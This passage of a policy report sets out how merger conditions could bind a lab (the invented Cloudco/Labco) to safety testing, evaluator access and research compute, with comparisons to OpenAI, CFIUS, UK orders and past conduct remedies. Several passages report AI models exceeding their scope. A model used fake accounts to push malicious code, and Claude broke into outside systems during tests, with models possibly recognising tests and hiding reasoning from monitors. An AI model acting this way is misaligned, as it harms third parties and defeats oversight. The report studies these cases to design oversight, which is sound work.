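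OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October exposed another gap in the memorandum, which gives the nonprofit evaluator METR no right of access and gives staff no protection when they talk to an evaluator. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, was told he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, an evaluator clause for Labco would need to cover both access and staff protection.

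OpenAI has met the terms that are easy to check. It had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors were not also on the corporation's board, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the second such director in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the deal's first year, calls this the bare minimum because the other nine directors sit on both boards. The review wrongly claims that the memorandum requires OpenAI to staff and resource the safety committee properly. The memorandum should have included that requirement.

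Some critics want Bonta to review the arrangement again before OpenAI sells shares to the public. In a letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked him to evaluate whether the nonprofit's structure and its record under the memorandum protect adequately against conflicts of interest. A share sale would add many investors with a financial interest in weakening the terms.

### Security agreements with foreign investors

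Foreign-investment screening covers more AI companies than charity law does, because most frontier labs are not controlled by a charity. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller investments in sensitive technology. If a deal threatens national security, CFIUS can negotiate a mitigation agreement, impose conditions or refer the deal to the president, who can block it. CFIUS can legally accept an agreement only if it expects the terms to be effective and verifiable.

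These agreements are much more practical than OpenAI's memorandum. A company typically has to appoint a government-approved security officer and limit which of the foreign owner's staff can see source code or customer data, or enter certain buildings. It may also have to pay for an outside monitor who reports to the government and an auditor who checks the records.

CFIUS can also impose substantial fines. T-Mobile, whose main owner is German, signed a security agreement in 2018 to win approval for its merger with Sprint. In 2024 CFIUS announced that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for failing to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and to report it promptly. Until late 2024, the maximum fine for breaking such an agreement was $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. The government then raised the fixed sum to $5 million and added a third alternative,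 the value of the offender's stake in the American business.

The TikTok case shows the limits of this approach for AI. The app's recommendation algorithm is a machine-learning system, and the Chinese company ByteDance owned the app. American officials feared that China could use TikTok to collect data or influence what people saw. In August 2022 TikTok offered a draft agreement of about 90 pages. Under it, a separate American subsidiary would hold users' data, the software company Oracle would inspect the source code, and the government could order a shutdown if TikTok broke certain terms.

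Officials rejected the draft, largely because they did not believe anyone could verify compliance. The source code had about two billion lines, which by one estimate would have taken Oracle three years to review. Congress then passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned. Checking a frontier model would be harder in one respect, because even its makers cannot tell from its code how it will behave. A condition on Labco that required a particular test on a particular date would be easier to police than one that required the model to be safe.

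The British government has a similar power under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. A minister can make a "final order" that blocks a deal, unwinds it or sets conditions, if the order is necessary and proportionate to address a national security risk. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the government of certain deals in advance. Breaking an order is a crime, and the government can fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

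In May 2024, a minister issued a final order imposing national security conditions on Vodafone's merger with Three. The companies had to set up a national security committee inside the merged business to oversee sensitive work, and accept outside audits of their plans for combining the networks. Months later, the CMA cleared the merger with investment conditions. Neither the minister nor the CMA had to extend its powers to cover the other's subject. Parliament could divide the work on an AI merger in the same way.

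In the chip industry the government has tended to prefer a sale or a ban. In November 2022 it ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh factory it had bought the year before. In July 2022 it had stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The Manchester case is relevant to acquihires because it shows that the Act can apply to a technology licence even if nobody buys a company. A minister might therefore be able to review a deal in which Cloudco licensed Labco's models, if the technology had a sufficient connection with the UK.

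Both systems are about national security, and most of their conditions are meant to keep technology and data away from the wrong people. A rule that protects Labco's models from theft would fit well, but a rule that Labco test whether a model deceives its users would fit only if officials treated such deception as a security risk. CFIUS can review only deals that involve a foreign investor, so it could not review this one if Cloudco and Labco were both American.

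### Microsoft's assurances on G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Under the deal, G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. G42 had worked with Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried that advanced chips and models might reach China through it. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

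Microsoft and G42 signed what they called a binding agreement to develop AI securely and responsibly. They negotiated it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, and it included assurances to both. They did not publish the text, so outsiders know more about the subjects it covers (such as security, access to technology and compliance with American trade law) than about what it requires. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. This makes Microsoft responsible for policing a company in which it owns shares, so Microsoft would itself lose money if a dispute damaged G42.

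The American government's power came mainly from export controls. Microsoft needed licences to send the most advanced chips to the Emirates, and officials could attach conditions to each licence. One reported in late 2024 required Microsoft to keep people from countries under American arms embargoes out of the data centre that would use the chips. This leverage lasts longer than a merger authority's because a company that breaks its promises may later need another licence. It works only while the company needs to export controlled technology.

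### Data security in the Google search judgment

The Google case is legally the closest of these cases to a merger remedy because it is about competition. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share some of its search index and data about users' searches with "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies that compete with Google's search engine.

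To qualify, a competitor must meet data-security standards and accept regular audits of its security and privacy. It must also show that it plans to compete in search and must pose no risk to national security. A technical committee of outside experts, in fields such as software engineering, AI and data security, recommends the standards and carries out the audits. The Justice Department and the states that sued Google approve the standards and decide who qualifies. Google pays for the committee, which also helps the department and the states check that Google is complying. The judgment lasts six years. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data-sharing terms during the appeal.

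Judge Mehta could require all this under the ordinary rule that an antitrust remedy must restore competition. Sharing the data restores competition but also spreads sensitive records of what people search for, so the security terms control a danger that the remedy creates. The same reasoning could support a safety condition in a merger. If a court made Cloudco license Labco's models to competitors, it could require each competitor to protect the models from theft and perhaps to test any modified version before release.

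This route binds the companies that receive something, and it justifies protection only against the risks of sharing, so it would not justify an order about how Cloudco tests models it does not share.

### Comparing the terms

The table separates the American and British systems of investment screening because their sanctions differ.

| Case | Legal basis | Precision of the terms | Monitor | Sanction |
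|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | State charity law | Precise on who decides, with no required tests | The two attorneys general | Court order, with no set fine |
| US investment screening | National security law | Usually detailed, rarely published | Government agencies, often with a security officer and an outside monitor | Fine of up to the value of the deal, or more in some cases |
| UK final orders | National security law | Published only in summary | Government, sometimes with outside auditors | Fine of up to 5% of turnover or £10 million; prison |
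| Microsoft/G42 | Contract, backed by export controls | Not published | Microsoft and the US government | Arbitration, or refusal of the next licence |
| Google search | Antitrust judgment | Left to standards that the committee recommends | Technical committee, paid by Google | Contempt of court; a competitor that fails the standards gets no data |

The best-monitored terms in the table concern access to data, code or buildings. An auditor can usually tell from logs whether an unauthorized person opened a file. OpenAI's terms come closest to AI safety in the full sense, but they have the weakest monitoring. That may be because there was no agreed checklist for a safe lab in 2025, so the states put a committee in charge instead.

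None of these powers would easily cover Cloudco's purchase of Labco. Labco is not a charity, an all-American deal involves no foreign investor, and export controls would apply only if chips or models went abroad. The Google judgment followed years of litigation over an existing monopoly. A British minister could review the deal if Labco had enough activity in the UK, but would have to treat the loss of an external evaluator as a threat to national security.

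## How would the conditions be written and policed?

OpenAI's agreement with California protected an existing safety committee but named no test that a model had to pass. An order for Cloudco and Labco would need more detail, because a company that faces a fine can fairly ask what it was supposed to do. The CMA groups the risks of conduct remedies under four headings, and all of them apply to AI:

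- Specification: nobody can tell what counts as compliance. The CMA's example is a promise of access "on fair and reasonable" terms. "Adequate testing" would be just as vague.
- Circumvention: the company keeps to the wording and does the harm another way, for instance by running every test but allowing two days for all of them.
- Distortion: the remedy skews the market, as a waiting period might if it sent Labco's customers to a less careful lab.
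- Monitoring: the authority cannot see or understand what the company is doing, or acts too slowly for the industry.

The clauses below are invented. They assume the authority has found that labs compete on how reliably their agents follow instructions and that the merger would weaken this competition. The free compute in clause 4 would usually also need a public-interest law.

### Which models would the order cover?

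> 1. A "Covered Model" is any AI model developed by the Company that scores at least as high on the Annex A capability tests as Labco's best model did at closing. The Company shall run those tests on every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used to train that Labco model. The Company "deploys" a model when it first supplies the model to a customer or first lets it work unattended on the Company's own systems.

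An order that applied only when Cloudco released a model to the public would be simpler, but it would miss models used internally, and labs often use their best models internally first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased model that, as of July, was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

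The order includes capability tests because compute alone is a poor guide to a model's capability. Training methods improve, so a later model can match Labco's best with much less compute. The one-tenth rule stops Cloudco from avoiding the order by not testing a model, though the order could still miss a very efficient small model.

### A safety framework that Cloudco cannot quietly weaken

The shortest safety commitment would be "The Company shall follow its published safety framework," but Cloudco could rewrite the framework the next day. Labs revise these documents often. Between its February and August 2026 risk reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, along with its rules on redaction and review.

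Some revisions may be improvements, but others remove promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin says the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objects to a second, weaker document, which has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Even if he is right, Cloudco could make the same changes without breaking an order that used the short wording.

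The authority could instead freeze the framework as it stood on the day of the merger. Cloudco would then know exactly what it had to do, but the text would soon be out of date. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, it deliberately gave the model internet access, its standard practice for cyber tests. The model's behaviour affected real people and organisations, and AISI no longer tests that way. An order that had copied the old procedure into an annex would have required Labco to keep using it. Tests also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that models now score too near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the results to be informative.

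A third version lets the framework change but not get weaker:

> 2. Before it deploys a Covered Model, the Company shall complete the steps in the safety framework in Annex B and file a signed certificate that lists each test, its date, the number of runs and the result. The Company may strengthen the framework at any time. It shall not make any other change, or move a commitment to another document, without the Authority's consent, which it must request 30 days in advance.

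It would be hard to decide what counts as weaker. Suppose Labco's framework requires extra security once a model can complete half of a set of research tasks, and Cloudco wants to replace the tasks with a survey of its engineers. A competition lawyer could not tell whether that lowers the standard. One check would be to apply the new text to Labco's last three models. If it would have required fewer precautions for any of them, Cloudco would have to explain why. This check would miss dangers that none of those models posed, so someone with technical knowledge would still have to read the proposal.

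Even when a threshold stays the same, the parties can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under the order, Cloudco could take the stricter precautions whenever the evaluator thought it plausible that a model had crossed the threshold, and keep them until an independent expert had settled the question.

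The certificate has to give the number of runs because dangerous behaviour may be intermittent. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each run had the same 21% chance of showing this behaviour, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing it. After 20 runs, the chance would have been below 1%.

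Cloudco should also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the order would need to define "serious". METR's June progress report (2026) offers a starting point. It plots incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's boundaries and how deceptive it was. An incident would score low on both if the agent deleted the wrong file and admitted it.

However, a company can only report what it notices, so Cloudco could honestly sign a certificate that is wrong. The same outside commentary says that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not spotted earlier, in one of the company's classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests).

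### Who may evaluate Labco's models?

> 3. At least 30 days before it deploys a Covered Model, the Company shall give the Evaluator the access listed in Annex C. The Evaluator shall send its full report to the Authority before deployment and a second report 60 days after deployment. The Evaluator may publish both reports, except details that would help someone cause serious harm or would reveal a trade secret. It may always state that it has omitted material and whether its conclusions depend on that material. The Company shall not penalise anyone for answering the Evaluator's questions.

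In October 2026 Anthropic set out its criteria for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under these criteria, evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it. Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators.

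Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. A merger order would solve the last problem, because Cloudco could not end the access without breaking the order.

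The social ties are harder to avoid, because many people who can evaluate frontier models have worked with the people who build them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he is moving to METR. His experience would make him better at evaluating Anthropic but less independent of it. The order could bar evaluators from assessing a former employer for a year and require them to disclose close relationships with its staff. The authority should choose the evaluator and let Cloudco object only on grounds of security or a conflict of interest.

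Cloudco would pay, but it should not control the payments. The authority could set a budget for the whole term at the start and have the monitoring trustee hold the money. Cloudco then could not punish a critical report by cutting the next year's fee.

### How much access does an evaluator need?

Recent reviews of Anthropic give unusually good evidence on this question, because METR has examined the same company with different levels of access.

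In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because its safeguards were good. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

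A document review can catch poor reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" in an earlier report, and that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion about automated research. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests of the model. An evaluator without such tests would have had little reason to agree.

Deeper access made a more specific finding possible. METR reached its view on the early-warning threshold during an assessment for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. Six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

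Anthropic could still redact the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable aim, and a competition authority would also be wary of passing one lab's secrets to another. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might differ.

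In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that labs' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so evaluators should investigate and publish evidence instead of only delivering verdicts. Other labs could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge the evaluator's work. Clause 3 partly meets this concern by giving the authority the full report. If Cloudco and the evaluator disagreed about a redaction, the authority could decide, whereas under a voluntary arrangement the company usually decides.

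An evaluator also learns less about a model's behaviour from documents and interviews than from running it. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press a developer to approve it. But a test doesn't always show why a model behaved as it did. Newer Claude models did better when AISI repeated the exercise, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Better training may have helped, or the models may have recognised the test. An evaluator would be more likely to find out which if it could compare test results with records of ordinary use.

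Annex C should therefore list the model with and without its safeguards, earlier versions of it, its written reasoning, logs of its use inside the company, incident records and interviews with staff. The list would need a yearly review. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, so the written reasoning may become less useful.

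A duty to hand over records can help before an evaluator reads any of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Only while collecting material to share with METR did Anthropic discover that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. Six people reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 13 years to read them all. The evaluator would therefore need its own search tools and enough compute to run them.

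Thirty days is a compromise. An evaluator that works before deployment cannot know how the model will behave with millions of users. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a serious incident. The second report in clause 3 is meant to capture such evidence.

If the evaluator reported a serious danger that Cloudco had not dealt with, the authority could extend the wait by another 30 days while it took advice, but the evaluator would not have a veto. Annex C should also require anyone who tests a model without its safeguards to use a network with no route to outside systems. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests that were supposed to be offline, so testing under an access clause without this rule could cause the kind of harm the clause was meant to prevent.

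### Turning 2% of compute into a quantity

> 4. Each year the Company shall supply Approved Researchers, free of charge, with chip-hours equal to 2% of the number of its AI chips multiplied by the hours in that year. It shall supply these chip-hours on each type of chip in proportion to that type's share of its fleet, and in blocks that the Research Panel requests at least 60 days in advance.

If Cloudco has 100,000 chips, its duty is

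100,000 × 0.02 × 8,760 hours = 17,520,000 chip-hours a year.

At an invented price of $3 an hour, that would be worth about $53 million. Researchers could use 2,000 chips all year, 10,000 chips for 73 days, or the whole fleet for just over a week. Many small projects could share the 2,000 chips, but an experiment on how a large model learns might need 10,000 connected chips at once. Without the rule on blocks, Cloudco could offer only scattered hours in the middle of the night.

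Without the rule on chip types, Cloudco could supply all 17.5 million hours on its oldest chips. If its newest chips were four times as fast, researchers would get a quarter of the computing power they would get from the newest. The trustee should also count only the hours that Cloudco delivers. Otherwise, if the machines were available 95% of the time, researchers would lose almost 900,000 hours a year.

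A panel of scientists with no ties to Cloudco would choose the recipients from among those Cloudco could supply under export law. Recipients would have to publish their results and could not sell the models they trained. Cloudco could measure how many chips each project used but should not read the research, since some of it might be about faults in Cloudco's own models.

Compute is also of limited use to researchers without access to the model. A university team with a million chip-hours can study models whose developers have published the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), but it can't look inside Labco's model unless the order also grants access to it. For many projects, that access would be more useful than the chips.

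### Would shared compute make AI safer?

An allowance of this size could also train a powerful new model. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed in practice, completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ over 17.5 million hours. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

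The order should therefore limit the compute used to train any one model. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would be roughly 700,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the annual allowance. The cap would have to count later training of the same model, because otherwise a team could split one large project into several small ones. Larger experiments could go ahead with the panel's consent.

The cap would not completely remove the problem, because safety research can also make AI more capable. A method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably reduces the risk of accidents and makes the agents easier to sell. The publication rule at least prevents one company from keeping such a method to itself, though it spreads the method to careless developers.

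Providing compute to rival labs raises a bigger conflict. Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, cheap compute for Labco's rivals could increase that pressure and help more companies build dangerous models. But competition law supports this term more firmly than the others.

The conflict is smaller if the order only preserves what the rivals would have had without the merger. It could require Cloudco only to renew the rivals' existing contracts and let their capacity grow as fast as Labco's. Development would then go no faster than if the companies had stayed separate. Someone who thinks that pace is too fast would still be dissatisfied, but a competition authority has no power to slow an industry down.

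A promise to charge rivals the same price as Labco would also give them little protection once Cloudco owns Labco, because whatever Labco pays stays in the group. Cloudco could double the price for everyone, and the group would lose nothing on what Labco pays. A better benchmark would be the price Cloudco charges large customers outside the AI business, or the price in the rivals' contracts before the merger. The rivals' hours should not count towards the 2% for researchers, or Cloudco could meet its safety duty by selling to its usual customers.

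### Duration, changes and penalties

The International Competition Network recommends that long-lasting remedies allow for changed circumstances, and notes that they commonly have an end date. A merger is permanent, but nobody today can write sensible testing rules for the AI models of 2040. The table gives one set of terms for the three conditions, and shows what a monitoring trustee could check and what would need an AI safety body.

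| | Safety commitment | Evaluator access | Compute for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of compliance | Certificate filed before deployment, covering every test in Annex B | Evaluator confirms that it had each item in Annex C for 30 days | Chip-hours delivered, by type of chip |
| Trustee can check | Dates, signatures, number of runs | Log-in records, payments, complaints from staff | Meter readings, invoices, waiting times |
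| Safety body must check | Whether the tests are any good, and whether a change weakens them | Whether the evaluator is competent, and whether a redaction hides a danger | Whether a project is dangerous |
| Duration | Five years | Five years | Three years, because chips date quickly |
| How to change it | Authority's consent, after a check against past models | Yearly review of Annex C | Review if the fleet doubles or halves |
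| Sanction | No deployment without a certificate, then fines | No deployment until the 30 days have run, then fines | Missing hours owed twice over, then fines |

The commitment and the evaluator clause should lapse early if a new law imposes equivalent duties. Otherwise Cloudco would have to satisfy two sets of officials about the same test.

The bar on deployment matters more than the fines, especially in the United States. In 2025, a company that broke an FTC order faced a penalty of about $53,000 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation. If Cloudco skipped the evaluator's 30 days and the FTC counted one violation a day, the penalty would be about $1.6 million, which could easily be less than a successful model's monthly sales. In the UK, the CMA can fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for breaking an undertaking, and the EU's maximum is 10%. Even a large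 fine comes too late if Cloudco has published a model's weights, because people who have downloaded them can keep them.

Disputes would need quick decisions. The CMA's guidance provides for independent adjudicators as well as trustees. An order could give a technical adjudicator ten working days to decide, for example, whether an evaluator had received the logs it asked for. Cloudco would have to comply with the decision during any appeal.

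### Bringing in an AI safety body

A competition authority could police much of this order with its existing staff, but it would need outside help with the technical judgements in the table.

In the UK, AISI could make those judgements. It has no legal power to enter a lab, but Cloudco could agree in its undertakings to admit AISI and answer its questions, and the CMA could then enforce that promise. AISI would only advise, because the CMA cannot hand its statutory decisions to another body. Ofcom's oversight of the Vodafone/Three investment plan is a partial model, although Ofcom already had powers over both companies. The CMA can also recommend government action at the end of a phase 2 case, so it could ask ministers to give AISI its own powers, though they could ignore the recommendation.

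The European Commission has an AI Office, but EU law restricts the use of information from a merger case to the purpose for which the Commission collected it. British law also limits what the CMA can pass on. The order should therefore contain Cloudco's written consent to share test results and incident reports with the safety body. Cloudco would probably ask for a promise that officials would not use the material to prosecute it for something else. A full promise would be unwise because a report might reveal a serious breach of the AI Act.

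In the United States, the FTC could appoint a private monitor and let it hire specialists. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under voluntary agreements with labs and could advise if willing. An order binds only Cloudco, so it cannot make a public body do the work. The agencies would need a separate agreement on staff and deadlines. The order would also need a fallback, such as letting a private expert make the decision if the safety body has not replied within 15 working days.

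If all three regimes reviewed the deal, they would also have to coordinate, or Cloudco could face three evaluators, three lists of tests and three waiting periods for the same model. The International Competition Network encourages authorities to align their timetables so that their remedies are compatible. For Cloudco, the obvious solution would be for the authorities to share one evaluator and one set of annexes, with each keeping its own power to enforce them.

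## Have conduct remedies worked?

The draft order for Cloudco consists almost entirely of conduct remedies, which are promises about future behaviour. Several authorities have reviewed past cases to see whether such promises worked. Their studies are of limited help because authorities have always preferred asset sales, which leaves few conduct remedies to study.

### What the studies measured

In the first large European study, the Commission's own *Merger Remedies Study*, Kopke, Kraak and colleagues (2005) examined 96 remedies from 40 merger decisions made between 1996 and 2000, mainly by interviewing sellers, buyers and trustees. They counted a sale as fully effective if the business remained a viable competitor, and an access remedy as fully effective if it removed the fear that the merged company would shut others out. They found that 57% of remedies were fully effective, 24% were partly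 effective and 7% were ineffective. The effectiveness of the rest was unclear.

Access remedies did worst, with 40% fully effective. But only ten of the 96 remedies were access remedies, and the officials could judge the results of just five. The percentages imply that two were fully effective, two were partly effective and one failed. One more success would have raised the rate to 60%, above the 56% for ordinary sales.

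Some remedies failed because officials struggled to define "fair" or "non-discriminatory" terms in advance, because monitoring was often inadequate, and because companies that obtained access to a technology did not always get the know-how to use it.

American results look better. The FTC (2017) reviewed all 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and studied 50 of them in depth, using interviews and sales data. It called a remedy a success if competition stayed at its old level or returned to it within two to three years, and a partial success if that took longer. On this measure, 69% of the 50 succeeded, 14% partly succeeded and 17% failed. Every sale of a complete, running business succeeded. The FTC also rated its remedies for vertical mergers well, and these relied mostly on conduct terms. However, the sample included only a handful of vertical mergers, and the agency was evaluating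 its own work throughout the study.

John Kwoka, an American economist, looked at prices instead of asking participants. In 2015 he pooled published studies of 49 American mergers, 12 of which the agencies had cleared with remedies. According to *Remedies in EU Merger Control*, he found that prices rose by an average of 5.65% after mergers with a sale and by 13.33% after mergers with conduct terms. The 13.33% figure, which people who distrust conduct remedies often cite, comes from two mergers. FTC officials replied that Kwoka's whole sample was too small and came from unrepresentative industries. His averages also can't show how far prices would have risen without remedies.

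A similar 2016 study for the European Commission covered eight mergers with remedies and found that prices rose by only 1.64% afterwards. The researchers thought the gap between their result and Kwoka's probably came from how each study had chosen its sample.

The most detailed evidence on conduct remedies is British. Since 2007 the CMA and its predecessor have published evaluations of 23 merger remedies, collected in the CMA's *Merger remedy evaluations* (2023). Seven of the 23 were conduct remedies, a deliberately high share. Staff, or outside consultants in the five most recent evaluations, interviewed the merged company, its competitors and its customers, and asked whether the remedy had worked as expected. The CMA does not give a success rate because the cases are too few and too varied. It concludes that conduct remedies carry much higher risks than sales and take more work, especially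 after the deal has closed.

Altogether, then, the case against conduct remedies rests on thin statistics. Individual cases explain more.

### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

In January 2010 the Justice Department allowed Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, to merge with Ticketmaster, the dominant American ticket seller. Live Nation had just begun selling tickets itself, so the merger removed a new competitor. It also let one company both supply the concerts that venues needed and sell those venues ticketing services.

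Under the structural part of the settlement, Ticketmaster sold a ticketing business called Paciolan and licensed its own software to AEG, a competing promoter. AEG soon chose to build a ticketing service with another partner instead. The conduct part barred the merged company for ten years from refusing concerts to a venue because the venue used another ticket seller, and from making its concerts conditional on a Ticketmaster contract. But the company could still offer concerts and ticketing together, and use its own business judgement about where to send its artists.

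A ban on retaliating against venues that drop Ticketmaster is hard to police. Suppose a venue drops Ticketmaster and gets four Live Nation concerts the next year instead of ten. Live Nation might be punishing the venue, or the bands might have preferred a bigger hall in the next city. An official can count the concerts but has to infer why there were fewer. The venue knows more, but it may not complain because it wants to keep the other four concerts.

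In December 2019, more than nine years into the settlement, the Justice Department said that Live Nation had repeatedly violated it by threatening to withhold concerts from venues and retaliating against some that left Ticketmaster. Live Nation denied this but agreed to new terms. The new terms extended the settlement by five and a half years, to the end of 2025, and clarified that threatening to withhold even some concerts would be a breach. They also added an independent monitor and an automatic penalty of $1 million per violation. Live Nation's revenue in 2019 was about $11.5 billion, so each penalty equalled roughly 45 minutes of revenue.

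The department gave up on this approach in May 2024. With 30 attorneys general, it sued Live Nation for monopolisation and asked the court to break up the company. In March 2026, days after the trial began, the department settled on terms that let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. Most of the states continued the case, and in April a jury found for them, which left the judge to decide on a remedy. The verdict suggests that the 2010 terms failed to keep the market competitive, though it doesn't prove every alleged breach of them because it covers a wider range of conduct.

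### The attempt to create a fourth mobile carrier

When T-Mobile bought Sprint, the number of national mobile networks in the United States fell from four to three. In July 2019, the Justice Department planned to help Dish, a satellite television company, become the fourth national carrier. Dish bought Sprint's prepaid brands, including Boost, for $1.4 billion and gained more than nine million customers. T-Mobile also had to carry Dish's customers on its own network for seven years, offer Dish at least 20,000 cell sites that T-Mobile no longer wanted, and let Dish buy some of Sprint's radio spectrum later. Dish promised the FCC that its own network would reach 70% of the population by June 2023.

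Several states thought the plan unrealistic and sued to stop the merger. They lost in February 2020, partly because the judge believed Dish would become a serious competitor.

This remedy combined a sale with conduct terms, and both parts had problems. T-Mobile decided to shut down Sprint's older network in 2022, sooner than Dish had expected, when many Boost customers still had phones that depended on that network. The Justice Department told the companies in 2021 that it had grave concerns, and T-Mobile delayed the shutdown by three months. Dish met its 70% target, but few people chose its network. Dish let its option on the Sprint spectrum lapse in 2024 because it could not raise the $3.6 billion. By mid-2025 Boost had just over seven million customers.

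That summer the FCC questioned whether Dish's parent, EchoStar, was using its spectrum properly. EchoStar agreed to sell large parts of it to AT&T and SpaceX for about $40 billion in total and began to rely on other companies' networks to serve Boost's customers, which left the country with three national networks again.

T-Mobile could fully meet many of its duties without producing a fourth carrier, because the result also depended on Dish's money and skill. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Britain after the dairy company Müller bought part of its competitor Dairy Crest in 2015. The remedy was meant to help a smaller dairy, Medina, compete for supermarket contracts, and it included a firewall to stop Müller from learning Medina's business secrets. Medina went bust even though, according to the CMA, the monitoring trustee said that Müller took the firewall seriously and followed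 all of the trustee's recommendations.

### A gas store that stayed open to competitors

The CMA's best example of a conduct remedy that worked comes from the 2002 purchase of Rough, a gas storage field under the North Sea, by Centrica, the owner of British Gas. Rough held 76% of Britain's gas storage capacity, and Centrica's competitors needed that storage to get through the winter. The Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, feared that Centrica would favour its own business, exploit inside information about the site and invest too little in expanding it.

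Centrica avoided a forced sale by accepting 20 linked restrictions, which lawyers turned into a 130-page document. It had to sell all of Rough's capacity on equal terms and could reserve no more than 20% for itself, a limit that fell to 15% over five years. It also had to run the storage business separately from its gas traders, with an information firewall between them.

The CMA describes an unusually thorough system of checks. Centrica reported every failure at the site that lasted 15 minutes or more, and it had to tell all customers about significant ones at the same time. Ofgem, the energy regulator, then looked at Centrica's trades around that time for signs that its traders had known early. About 2,500 employees a year confirmed that they were following the rules, and the company's auditors checked the compliance reports every quarter. The system cost Centrica about £2 million to set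 up and as much as £350,000 a year to run. Ofgem's part of the work took slightly less than one full-time employee.

By October 2005 Rough's capacity had grown by 5%. The evaluators thought the cap had encouraged this, since a company limited to a fixed share can store more of its own gas only if the whole facility grows. Customers and competitors reported no breaches.

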